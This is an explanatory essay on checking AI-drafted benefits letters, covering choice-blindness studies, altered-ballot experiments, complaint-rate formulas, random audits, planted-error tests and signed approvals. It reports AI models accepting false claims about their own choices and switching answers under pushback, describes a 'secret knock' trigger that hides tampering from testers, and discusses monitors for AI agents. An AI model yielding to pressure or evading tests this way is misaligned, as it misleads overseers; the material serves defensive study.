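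The researchers then compared five ways of dividing the work. Each participant judged 40 statements, eight under each arrangement. When people made every decision, they were significantly more accurate if they saw the AI's estimates. A coarse signal with three levels, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", worked about as well as the exact probabilities. When the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest, showing those people its estimates made no detectable difference. Most of the benefit came from giving each statement to either the person or the AI, whichever was better at judging it, and very little came from having both work on the same statement.

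The AI in that experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, the researchers estimate that the best division of work would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. An agency that has promised that a person will decide every case can't do that, but it can still use the finding that showing the advice was better than hiding it.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested how precise AI advice should be in an experiment with 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors. The specialists reviewed simplified versions of real loan applications and earned ten cents each time they approved a loan that the borrower repaid on time or denied one that the borrower did not. Some had no AI, some saw the AI's exact score for each application, and the rest learned only whether the score was above a threshold of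 30%, 50% or 70%.

Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% were four percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and six points more accurate than those without AI. The exact score therefore improved accuracy by only about two points. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the simpler signal than with the exact score. Less information can help because people misread some scores. A specialist who sees 55% may hesitate and wrongly deny the loan. If she knows only that the score is above 50%, it could be anywhere from 51% to 99%, so she is more likely to approve.

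But these specialists knew nothing useful that the AI did not, so almost any display that made them follow it more would have raised their accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues note this difference when comparing the two experiments, since their own fact-checkers did add information. An officer who has spoken to the claimant is more like the fact-checkers. If a blunt "refuse" leads her to discount what he told her on the phone, the display that helped the loan specialists could make her decisions worse.

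The loan specialists' gains also varied widely. The men and women did equally well without AI, but the men improved nearly four times as much as the women with it, which Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute to the men's greater willingness to rely on it. Specialists with less experience did worse without AI and improved more with it.

Both experiments had known correct answers, since a database recorded which statements were true and the lender knew which borrowers had repaid. An agency has no such record of whether a sore back was good cause to leave a job. If officers agree with the tool more often after the agency introduces it, their decisions may have become more accurate or just more like the tool's, and the agency can't tell which from the rate of agreement.

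### Writing down a judgement before opening the draft

The obvious remedy is for the officer to read the file and record an outcome and a short reason before opening the draft. In the warehouse case she might write, "Refuse, six weeks. Left over shifts; doctor's note came later." She should also be able to write "unsure, ring the doctor", because that is the answer she is most likely to drop once she sees a draft.

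*To Trust or to Think* (2021) offers some support. It concludes that cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make people think for themselves before they accept a suggestion, can reduce overreliance on AI. In earlier studies, when an AI was wrong, people on average decided worse than they would have without it, even if it gave explanations. The paper attributes this to quick, intuitive thinking, which people use most of the time and which an explanation does not necessarily interrupt. Having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion does interrupt that kind of thinking.

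However, relying less on the AI does not always lead to better decisions. The fact-checkers already trusted their own information too much, and an officer who has written "refuse" has one more reason to defend it when the draft's "award" is correct. Agarwal and colleagues attribute at least 7.7% of their participants' wrong answers to mistakes in combining the AI's estimate with what they knew themselves. Handling the two separately could therefore prevent some errors, but they calculate that collecting people's own assessments would add negligible accuracy wherever the AI can decide its confident cases alone. They also warn that people might report strategically. If a supervisor compares first judgements with drafts, officers may learn to write down whatever decision the tool usually drafts.

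The main drawback is time. If the extra step takes ten minutes per letter and an office sends 200 letters a day, it adds 33 hours of work a day, enough to occupy about four officers.

An agency could test whether reading the draft first changes decisions by having officers judge a random tenth of cases before they see the draft. Suppose they refuse 40% of those claims, and 46% of the claims where they see the draft first. Random selection makes the two sets of cases alike on average, so with 1,000 cases in the first set and 9,000 in the second, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The agency could conclude that seeing the draft first was producing about six extra refusals in every hundred cases. To find out whether those refusals were right, it would need experienced officers to decide some of the cases again without seeing the draft or the first decision.

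The early note also records the officer's decision independently of the tool, which a click on "approve" does not. If the archive later shows six months, the officer can point to her note of six weeks, and auditors can compare such notes with the letters that went out. This requires the system to store the note, with the time, before it shows her the draft, and to keep it where neither the tool nor its vendor can alter it. The tool must also have no access to the note until it has produced the draft. If its input includes "refuse", it may write a refusal to match, and its agreement with the officer would then not count as a second opinion.

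## Would people notice if their own choice had been changed?

Suppose an officer decides on a refusal of six weeks and clicks "approve", and the final letter on her screen then reads "six months". Psychologists have put people in comparable situations since 2005, and in their best-known experiments most of the changes went unnoticed. A change to her own decision should still be easier to catch than a mistake in a draft, which she can miss because she never knew the right answer.

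### Swapped photographs and reversed opinions

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid both pictures face down and slid one across the table. On some rounds the participant then picked it up and explained the choice. Each person judged 15 pairs, and in three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face.

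Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) when they happened. The researchers interviewed everyone afterwards, asking increasingly pointed questions before revealing the trick. Even counting later claims to have noticed something, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Participants with unlimited time to choose did slightly better, but they still noticed no more than 27% of the swaps when they happened.

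Many participants justified choices they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the substituted face had. Others described the face they had actually picked, for instance by mentioning a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Independent raters judged the explanations given after a swap to be as detailed, emotional and confident as those given when there was no swap. The researchers used the term "choice blindness" for people's failure to notice that a choice presented as theirs is not the one they made.

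Of the participants who had missed every swap, 84% believed that they would notice one if it happened. So an officer's assurance that she would spot an altered letter is weak evidence that she would.

Most people don't care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) repeated the test with moral and political opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave each a clipboard with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a glued slip of paper had come away, reversing the meaning of two statements but leaving the ratings unchanged. The researcher asked participants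 to read their answers aloud, summed up their position ("so you do agree that...?") and asked for their reasons.

Participants immediately noticed 33.8% of the reversed principles and 48.6% of the reversed issues. 69% accepted at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People noticed more often when they had rated a statement strongly, but still missed 31.4% of the reversals where they had chosen 1 or 9. Those who described their moral convictions as strong were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

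It is unclear how long such a reversal lasts. Earlier Swedish research found that reversed answers on a political survey shifted people's voting intentions, but Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues found no such shift in Argentina (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Their participants were also less confident about altered answers than about genuine ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration.

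A benefits decision is more like an opinion on a current issue than a preference between faces, because the officer has read a file and has reasons. That suggests she would notice more than 13% of changes, though nobody in these experiments was deciding real cases. If the archive shows six months and a tribunal asks her why, she may answer fluently and sincerely, but her answer would not prove that she chose six months.

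### Choosing between AI answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) moved the test to a screen and to AI-written text. The study concerns how developers train chatbots. They pay people to pick the better of two AI answers, then use the recorded choices to steer the model.

Fifty people from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, each judged 20 pairs of answers. In ten of the rounds, a second page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for an explanation. Four of those ten pages showed the answer the person had rejected. The page did not label the answer as A or B or show the other answer, so participants had to rely on memory. They raised no objection in 91% of the 200 swaps.

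One participant picked a reply explaining how Venus, the morning star, came to be associated with the Devil. The next page showed the other reply instead, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the sun and moon. The participant praised this second reply as specific and accurate.

The 91% probably overstates how many swaps fooled people. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person wrote in their explanation that this was not the answer they had picked. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation fitted the original choice better than the substitute, so the person still had some memory of it. In 21% the explanation fitted the substitute, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that silent doubts make no difference to the training data, because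 the platform stores the same choice either way. Similarly, if the officer at the benefits office feels vaguely uneasy but still clicks, the archive records six months.

The sample was small, at 50 people, and each person contributed four of the 200 swaps, so the swaps were not independent tests. All 18 objections came from 11 people. Wu calculated the margin of error as if the swaps were independent, so the resulting range of 86% to 94% undetected is probably too narrow.

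The unfamiliar text limits the result more. Participants compared short answers to other people's questions and had no stake in either answer. Their preferences seem to have been weak, since they agreed with the choices in the dataset only 56% of the time, and chance would give 50%. An officer who has spent half an hour on a claim knows her own decision better than the participants knew theirs. Wu's figure is a better guide to the small choices she makes along the way, such as which of two closing paragraphs to use, than to her decision on whether the man gets his benefit.

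AI models can do this kind of judging too, so Wu tested 15 of them from eight providers. Each model picked an answer and gave its reasons. Wu then congratulated it on preferring the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Unlike the human participants, the models still had their first reply in the text they were processing. When Wu repeated the test with a first reply that contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also accepted the false statement significantly more often, but six still almost never did.

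Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message stated the model's choice correctly but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model switched in 91% of trials. This figure covers 13 of the 15 models, because a coding error spoiled the test for the other two. Several of the 15 were small or already dated when the paper appeared, so newer ones may do better. Even so, an agency would gain little by asking an AI what the officer had decided, because the models that resisted the false statement did so with the help of stored text, which the agency could keep itself.

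Wu's third experiment tested what happens when swapped choices enter the training data. Developers use recorded choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, r. For each pair of answers, training reduces −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ converts the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. This quantity shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. If someone has swapped the two labels, training raises the score of the answer the person rejected relative to the one they chose.

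Wu trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on 160,800 pairs of answers. Different versions had 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels swapped at random. The usual test is accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It fell to chance, a drop of 17.4 points, only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

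The average gap between the two scores shrank much sooner, halving at a swap rate of about 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed what the models learned, while swapping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. People may be most likely to accept a swap when the options are close, so real swaps could do more harm than random ones.

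Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then judged the picks with a model trained on clean labels. At a swap rate of 50%, the picks were no better than random, but the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew.

These results don't show that real training data contain many swapped choices. Wu made the swaps, and the 91% measures how people reacted to them. For a benefits agency, the third experiment mainly shows a problem with measurement. If the agency retrains its tool on letters that officers have approved, a fair number of altered approvals could get into the training data while the accuracy figure that managers watch barely changes.

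### Altered ballots

Voting is a closer parallel to sign-off. With a ballot-marking device, the voter chooses on a touch screen and the machine prints the paper ballot that officials count. The paper protects the voter from a faulty or hacked machine only if she reads it.

Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020), in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using real voting machines that they had reprogrammed. The 241 participants thought they were trying out a new kind of voting machine. They voted in 13 contests from the city's 2018 ballot. The screen showed their choices correctly, but the machines altered one contest on every printed ballot. An observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds.

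Of the 241 voters, 91 received no special help. About 40% of those 91 looked at the printout, 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong, and 7.8% correctly described the change in an exit survey. The other 150 received a sign, a spoken prompt, or a spoken prompt with a written list of candidates to vote for.

| What voters received | Voters | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
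| No help | 91 | 39.7% | 6.6% |
| Sign above the ballot scanner | 30 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Reminder at check-in, before voting | 30 | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| After printing: told that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92.0% | 16.0% |
| After printing: asked whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 38.7% | 12.9% |
| Written list, and told that the paper is the official record | 13 | 100.0% | 38.5% |
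| Written list, and asked whether they had reviewed each selection | 21 | 95.2% | 85.7% |

Neither the sign nor the reminder at check-in helped, and 11 of the 30 voters in the sign group never noticed the sign. Prompts given after the ballot printed raised reporting to an average of 14%, about double the rate without help. The written list made by far the largest difference, but the two groups that had one were small, and only the group of 21 reported errors at a significantly higher rate. There is too little data to show how much the wording of the prompt matters.

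The researchers made the list at random, so it did not reflect anyone's real preferences. Eight of the 34 voters who received it voted differently, and only one of those eight noticed the altered contest. Among the 26 who followed the list exactly, 73% reported the error. The difference may mean that a list helps voters catch errors when it matches what they chose, or just that people who carefully follow one instruction also follow the next.

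Voters who noticed the change took about two minutes on average between printing the ballot and handing it in, compared with 43 seconds for the others. Some saw no reason to check the printed ballot after checking the screen. "I checked it on the screen, it better be right," one voter told a poll worker. An officer who has just read a draft carefully could easily feel the same about the final letter.

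### People who can check but don't

Two years later, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, had 64 participants in Houston vote on a similar machine from a list of candidates, which they kept afterwards. The researchers told them before they voted to look for any differences between the printed ballot and their votes, and later asked them to mark every error. The participants judged more than 99% of the 1,440 contests correctly, missing three changes and raising one false alarm.

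Most of the 1,440 contests were unaltered, so someone who marked nothing would have scored 84%. Judging by the study's design, the researchers altered 224 contests, and participants found 221 of them, or 98.7%. That rate is still remarkably high for people with no training in proofreading, and it held on ballots of 40 contests as well as on ballots of five.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory helps to explain the gap between Houston and Ann Arbor. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, pointed out that to catch a change, a voter has to decide to look at the paper and then spot the difference. Older studies had not separated people who looked and missed the change from people who never looked. In their mock election, 108 people voted from a list, and the machine altered at least one vote on each printout. Only 25 looked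 at the paper, but 19 of them (76%) found a change. The share who looked was 44% among voters who received reminders both on the screen and from a poll worker, and 2% among those who received none.

On this account, people can detect changes but do not usually check for them. Johansson and colleagues had already written in 2005 that they had "no doubt" most of their participants would have spotted the swapped photographs if asked to look for them.

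The habit of checking explains only part of the difference. In Ann Arbor, 36 of the 91 voters without help looked at the printout, but only seven could describe the change. When the poll worker told 25 voters that the paper was the official record, 23 of them looked and four reported an error. A two-second glance is a weak check, and these voters also had only their memory to check against. The Houston voters held a list in both experiments, which Kortum and colleagues acknowledge made the task a fairly simple visual comparison. Reliable detection seems to require a deliberate check against something written down.

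Real voters may behave differently, since their votes count. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore expect them to check their ballots more often than people in a mock election do. Ballot secrecy makes good evidence hard to get. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) describes an exit survey that showed voters a blank ballot and asked whether it matched the one they had voted on. But it says the survey was uncontrolled and can't be used to predict how often voters would verify a printout.

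### Designing the approval screen

These experiments suggest that timing matters. A prompt shown after the officer's last edit and before the letter goes out has a better chance of working than a banner above the draft or an earlier training session. The prompt should also show her the exact text that the system will store and send, although proving that the screen matches the stored file is a separate technical problem.

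The prompt should then ask her to compare the letter with her own note of what she intended. If she wrote the note before opening the draft, it serves the same purpose as the voters' list. The Houston participants took an average of 57 seconds to check a ballot with five contests. At that pace, an office that sends 200 letters a day, each with five points to compare, would spend a little over three hours a day on the comparison, plus the time to write the notes.

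A letter is harder to check than a ballot because the period may be in the middle of a paragraph. The software could make the comparison easier by highlighting the outcome, period, ground and appeal deadline in the letter itself. A separate summary box would be riskier, since faulty or hacked software could display a correct summary of a wrong letter, as the machines in Ann Arbor showed the right votes on the screen but printed one of them wrong. The officer can also use her note to check only the details she wrote down, so if she left out the appeal deadline, she has to remember the rules to notice that it has changed.

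Nobody has tested this routine on people who approve letters all day. Each voter in these experiments checked one ballot, and in nearly all of the experiments every ballot contained an error. The officer might check 40 letters in a day and find that they all match her notes, and the research on rare targets suggests her attention would drift. Kortum and colleagues also cite evidence that people heed warnings less the more often they see them. If the officer entered the outcome and the period in separate fields, a program could do part of the checking by blocking any letter that didn't match them. The program would have to run outside the system that produces the letters, or the same fault could affect both.

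An officer who notices a change may take it for her own mistake and not report it. When Hall and colleagues' participants caught a reversed statement, they assumed they had misread it or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected the form. In the Ann Arbor exit survey, 44 voters mentioned a discrepancy, and five of them thought it might have been their own mistake. An officer who finds "six months" in the final letter will probably conclude that she mistyped, correct it and go on to the next case. If the system keeps her note and the rejected text whenever the two differ, someone else can later check whether the same thing happened to several of her colleagues that week.

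## How much tampering can pass before anyone raises the alarm?

An officer who finds "six months" in a final letter will probably blame herself. If the agency collected reports of such errors, it might see a pattern, but only if the tampering produced enough of them. Bernhard and colleagues, who ran the experiment with altered ballots in Ann Arbor, also calculated how many reports officials should expect from an attack just large enough to change an election's result.

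### How many complaints an attack produces

Suppose n people vote and the winner leads by a fraction m of the votes. Moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two votes, so an attacker has to get nm/2 altered ballots past the voters. If voters notice, report and correct a fraction d of the altered ballots, only 1 − d of them survive. The attacker therefore has to alter nm/(2(1 − d)) ballots, and voters report a fraction d of those. Dividing by n gives the share of all voters who report a problem. If the attack changed the outcome, that share exceeds

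m·d / (2(1 − d)).

A lead of 0.5% triggers an automatic recount in many American states. With a lead that small, if voters noticed 6.6% of altered ballots, as those who had no help did, as few as 0.018% of all voters would report a problem, or fewer than one in 5,000. If they noticed 86%, as the most successful group did, about 1.5% would, or one in 67. Detection is 13 times as high in the second case, but complaints are more than 80 times as common, because each voter who corrects a ballot adds to the evidence and also forces the attacker to alter another one. Raising detection from 6.6% to 14% would increase the share of voters who complain only to about 0.04%.

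A benefits agency has no election result to overturn, so the margin doesn't matter. For k altered decisions to stand, an attacker must alter k/(1 − d) letters, and officers will report k·d/(1 − d) of them. The table shows the results for an attacker who wants 50 altered decisions among 10,000 approvals.

| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Letters altered | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
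| 6.6% | Voters without help (Bernhard and colleagues) | 54 | 3 or 4 |
| 9% | People shown the AI answer they had rejected (Wu) | 55 | 5 |
| 50% | Illustration | 100 | 50 |
| 86% | Voters with a list and a prompt (Bernhard and colleagues) | 357 | 307 |

Officers will also complain when nobody has altered anything, because they misremember a case or mistype a date. In *They may look and look, yet not see*, Stark and Xie (2022) asked whether officials could spot faulty voting machines by counting the voters who request a fresh ballot. They assumed that 0.5%, 1% or 1.5% of voters would request one even if the machines worked properly. At a 1% rate, the agency would receive about 100 mistaken complaints per 10,000 letters, and chance alone would often move that number by ten in either direction. Three or four more complaints would not stand out from that variation, but 307 more would roughly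 quadruple the total.

If the agency wants a 95% chance of noticing the attack and will accept a false alarm in one batch out of twenty, it needs about 37 complaints on top of the usual 100. That requires a detection rate of a little over 40%. Even this assumes that the agency knows its usual complaint rate exactly, but that rate would shift with every new form or rule change, as Appel and colleagues point out about ballots.

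Tampering is easier to detect when more people vote. In *On the security of ballot marking devices*, the computer scientist Dan Wallach calculates that with 1.2 million ballots, and only one voter in ten noticing a change, an attacker could move the margin by just 0.3% before requests for fresh ballots became suspicious. But at that limit the expected number of requests only just reaches the threshold, so the alarm would sound about half the time. Stark and Xie set a stricter standard, a 95% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To meet it for a 1% margin, with 7% of voters noticing and an ordinary request rate of 1%, they need 893,176 voters.

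The formula also assumes that the attacker picks victims at random. Software that displays letters can record how long each officer keeps one open, and an attacker could use those times to alter only the letters of officers who approve within seconds. Stark and Xie describe the same strategy against voters who use the audio interface or a foreign language, because those voters are less likely to check the printout.

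The agency also gets less warning when officers correct altered letters without telling anyone. If officers notice 86% of the changes but report only a tenth of those they notice, the attacker still has to alter 357 letters, but the agency receives about 31 complaints instead of 307.

An attacker, such as an employer with a grudge against a former worker, may also want to change only one decision. At a detection rate of 6.6%, a single altered letter has a 93% chance of going undetected, and counting complaints would not reveal it.

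### When a complaint proves nothing

*vVote* (2014) describes a voting system for the Australian state of Victoria. If a voter says that her printed receipt doesn't show the preferences she entered, officials can't tell whether the machine failed or she is mistaken or simply unhappy. The recommended procedure is to cancel her vote and let her cast another. Officials may treat a few such reports as voters' mistakes and keep using the machine, but they should investigate a large number.

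This is fair to the person who complains, but it doesn't help people who never noticed a change. At the benefits office, the agency would correct three or four letters and leave the other 50 uncorrected.

A fixed threshold for action is hard to choose. Appel and colleagues consider a rule that voids an election if one voter in 400 says that a machine changed their vote, and reject it because a few dishonest voters could then overturn any result. They also consider a rule that starts an investigation at the same threshold. Investigators might find malicious code, but a failure to find any would not rule out tampering.

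Appel and colleagues judge ballots by two standards, contestability and defensibility. Machine-marked ballots meet neither, because a voter who notices that the machine changed their vote can't prove it, and officials can't prove that a correct result is correct. Hand-marked ballots can meet both if officials guard them and audit the count.

Wallach proposes that officials gather evidence of tampering themselves, by casting test votes on the machines during the election and tracking requests for fresh ballots as they come in. He doesn't claim that a voter could prove her case. If a tester catches even one machine changing a vote, officials have proof of a crime. He compares a successful attack to a hurricane on election day, and says states need emergency laws that let them hold the vote again in either case. He concedes that nobody can recover what a voter intended once a machine has changed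 her vote, and that small local contests leave an attacker more room.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a statistical warning and a repeat election are enough. Appel and colleagues think they aren't, because a new election is expensive, different people may vote in it, and the same machines may fail again.

A benefits agency can avoid much of this dispute because its officers' approvals are not secret. A note written by the officer before she opens the draft makes her decision contestable, and it lets the agency defend the letter if she wrongly claims that someone changed it. Repeating one decision also takes far less work than repeating an election. A statistical warning would be a poor substitute here, because learning that 50 letters in 10,000 are false doesn't tell the warehouse worker whether someone altered his.

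### Testing the tool before use

An agency could run test cases to try to catch a faulty or altered tool before any officer relies on it. A case from Pennsylvania shows how such testing can fail even without an attacker.

In November 2023, voters in Northampton County voted yes or no on whether to keep each of two judges. An employee of the voting machines' manufacturer had made a programming mistake, so the printed record showed each answer next to the wrong judge's name. The mistake was visible only if a voter answered yes for one judge and no for the other. *Missing voting machine documents raise concern about Pa. county’s testing processes* (Walker, 2024) reports that the county's test ballots never included that combination, so the mistake went undetected in the October test. Voters noticed it first, the county executive said in WHYY's *Voting machines in one Pennsylvania county flip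 votes for judges* (2023). The machines count votes from a barcode, which was correct, so the mistake did not change the totals.

Voters caught this mistake quickly because it affected everyone who split their answers. An attacker would try to avoid anything so regular.

The county also struggled to show that it had tested its machines properly. Walker spent nearly 14 hours reviewing the paperwork and found more than 150 documents or sets of documents missing. None of the checklists gave a machine's serial number. On one, the inspector answered "no" to every question, including whether the machine's totals matched the test ballots. He may have filled in the form wrongly or tested a broken machine, and nobody could find out which machine it was. If an agency keeps records like these when it tests a drafting tool, it can't use the test to defend its decisions, even the correct ones.

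The number of possible cases soon limits how thorough testing can be. Stark and Xie counted the ways a voter could use a ballot-marking device, taking into account the choices made, the time taken and settings such as language and font size. For a short ballot with three contests they got 6.14 million combinations, and with more realistic assumptions about 3.4 × 10^48. A benefits claim contains free text, so the number of possible claims has no obvious limit. Testing is harder still if the tool can choose its own steps, because testers can't list every sequence of actions in advance, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues.

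If altered software changed 1% of cases at random, 300 tests would have a 95% chance of exposing it, because 1 − 0.99^300 is about 0.95. A sensible attacker would choose which cases to change. Wallach describes a "secret knock", an input that no reasonable tester would try and that switches on the malicious behaviour. At the benefits office, it might be one employer's name. The tool would then draft normally for every test claim that didn't mention that employer, however many tests the agency ran.

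Testers are more likely to catch tampering if they model their tests on real cases. Wallach thinks officials could build a realistic model of how people vote from old ballots and machine logs. But Stark and Xie calculate that officials would have to observe more than a million voters in detail to guarantee a 95% chance of catching changes to 5% of votes, and privacy law forbids observing even one voter that closely. A benefits agency has an easier task because it has its old claims and can run them through the tool again. This would still miss an attack aimed at an employer who doesn't appear in those claims.

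### Redoing a random sample of decisions

An audit checks letters that already exist, so it doesn't require guessing future cases. Someone picks letters at random, by rolling dice if necessary, and an experienced officer decides each case again from the source material. The attacker had to choose which letters to alter before the random picks were known, so targeting an unusual employer or a hasty officer does not protect the attacker.

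If a fraction p of the letters contains an alteration that the auditor would recognise, the chance of finding at least one in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 50 altered letters among 10,000, p is 0.5%, and about 600 checks give a 95% chance. A sample of that size would contain three altered letters on average and, at half an hour per letter, would take one officer about eight weeks to check.

The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of letters that the attacker altered. An agency that sends a million letters needs about 600 checks to find tampering with 0.5% of them, the same number as an agency that sends 10,000. But if the attacker alters only 50 of the million letters, the share falls to 0.005% and the agency needs about 60,000 checks. Small offices have to check a larger share of their letters. In Stark and Xie's example, a machine has altered 23 of 4,470 votes, and auditors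 would have to check 546 printouts, or 12% of the total. Even after 600 clean checks, the agency with 10,000 letters can be only about 95% confident that the attacker altered fewer than 50.

Most of the faults in such a sample will probably be accidental. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on AI summaries of clinical records that found invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. If letters had faults at those rates, 600 checks would turn up about nine letters with inventions and 21 with omissions, alongside the three that someone had altered. The auditor would need the earlier drafts or the officer's own note to tell the altered letters from the accidental errors. Officers can also disagree in good faith about whether a sore back was good cause to leave a job, so an auditor's disagreement with a decision is not by itself evidence of a fault. Correcting a wrong letter helps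 the claimant whatever caused the error.

The calculation fails if the auditor's only evidence came through the tool. Suppose someone has altered the tool so that it inserts an admission the warehouse worker never made, that he walked out over shifts, into the interview transcript. The tool drafts a refusal, and the officer reads the transcript and agrees. An auditor who later decides the case from the same transcript will also refuse. The agency could audit all 10,000 cases this way and find no tampering.

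More generally, let s be the share of altered cases in which original evidence survives outside the tool and the auditor looks at it. The chance of finding an alteration becomes 1 − (1 − ps)^n. If s is one half, the agency needs about 1,200 checks instead of 600. If s is zero, the chance is zero for any number of checks.

Election officials face the same limit. In a risk-limiting audit, they inspect randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If that evidence never appears, they count every ballot by hand. Appel and colleagues note that this can be very efficient. For a correct result with a 10% margin, about 70 ballots are enough to keep the chance of confirming a wrong winner below 5%. But if a machine printed the wrong votes on the paper, even a full hand count will confirm the wrong winner. The election technology specialist Eddie Perez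 said in MIT Technology Review's *New secure voting machines are still vulnerable* (2020) that "the audit is simply confirming how the papers got tabulated by automated equipment".

The benefits auditor therefore needs the employer's statement as the employer sent it, the recording of the telephone interview, and sometimes a call to the claimant. Wu found a similar requirement when testing whether statistics could reveal swapped choices in training data. The methods worked even with only 10% of the choices swapped, but they required either training several models or having data known to be clean. Wu also describes a real scoring bug that affected UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of rated AI answers. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, but people found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release.

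### Planting errors to measure detection

The number of complaints an attack would produce depends on d, and few agencies know their own value of d. An agency can estimate it by planting changes. For example, a supervisor changes "weeks" to "months" in some letters after the officer's last edit, counts how many officers report it, and stops every altered letter before it goes out. Changing a fact in the draft before the officer first reads it is a separate test, because an officer who notices changes to her own decision may still miss mistakes in someone else's text.

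*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a test of this kind for AI companies, where software monitors check the work of AI agents and pass suspicious cases to people. The companies would plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and measure the share that both the monitors and the people missed. According to the paper, nobody has yet published the results of such a test on the human reviewers.

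A small test can show that detection is poor, but it can't show precisely how good it is. If officers report 7 of 100 planted changes, the true rate is probably between 3% and 14%, and an attacker trying to get 50 altered decisions past them would provoke about two to eight complaints. If they report 86 of 100, the true rate is probably between about 78% and 91%, and the same attacker would provoke roughly 175 to 540 complaints.

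The result also depends on how hard the planted errors are to spot. An absurd sentence, like those that the police-equipment company Axon can plant in drafted reports, tests little more than whether the officer read the page. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which AI models reviewed scientific papers containing planted errors. The first errors were so basic that the models caught them all. To make harder ones, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. In one case, they removed the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. The equivalent at the benefits office would be a letter that leaves out the doctor's note.

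An agency could also model its planted errors on Lijo's errors in company figures, which imitate mistakes a tool might plausibly make, such as using a figure from an earlier period or another company. A planted error must also be a real error. For *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether AI models can find flaws in experiments, human reviewers compared the original and altered designs without knowing which was which, then judged whether the flaw was valid, ambiguous or invalid. An agency could ask two experienced officers to check its planted errors in the same way, so that it doesn't mark a colleague down for accepting a defensible letter.

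People catch a larger share of common errors than of rare ones, and planting errors makes them more common. A test that changes one letter in ten will therefore probably overstate how often officers would catch the changes in an attack on one letter in 200. Officers will also check harder if they know they are being tested. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, compares performance under neutral instructions with performance under an explicit instruction to look for errors. Testing officers under both conditions would show how often they catch changes in ordinary work and how much they could improve by checking more carefully.

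The agency should also count how often officers report changes to letters that nobody touched, because planted errors alone don't measure false alarms.

Testing like this carries risks. A planted letter could reach a claimant, who might lose money or miss a deadline. Officers may resent the exercise as a trap, or get used to it and dismiss a real alteration as another drill. An attacker who can read the list of planted letters could tamper with real ones during a test, when managers expect complaints. The agency should keep the list outside the drafting system and check every report against it the same day. If an officer reports a change that isn't on the list, someone should investigate before the letter goes out.

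## How can a system prove that the text approved is the text recorded?

Planted errors and random audits show roughly how many letters in a batch are wrong, but the warehouse worker who appeals needs to know whether the officer approved the "six months" in his own letter. A digital signature can answer part of that question if the officer applies it to the right file at the right moment.

### A signed approval, step by step

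First, the system puts the text into a canonical form, a standard form with rules for the order of fields, spacing and character encoding, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. Without it, two files that list the same outcome and period in a different order would have different hashes. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), a specification for purchases made by AI agents, requires a canonical form for approvals, which pass through several systems and may be needed as evidence months later. It does not require one for ordinary messages, which the recipient checks at once over the same connection.

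The fixed text that the officer signs should include the case number, the claimant's name and the date as well as the decision. If she signs only the words "benefit refused for six weeks", anyone can attach her valid signature to another claimant's file.

Software then computes the file's hash, and the officer signs the hash with her private key. Ideally the key never leaves a smart card that she unlocks with a PIN. Next, the system stores the letter, the signature and a certificate, in which a trusted body states that the matching public key belongs to her. The system keeps the whole letter because a hash can expose a change but can't restore the original wording.

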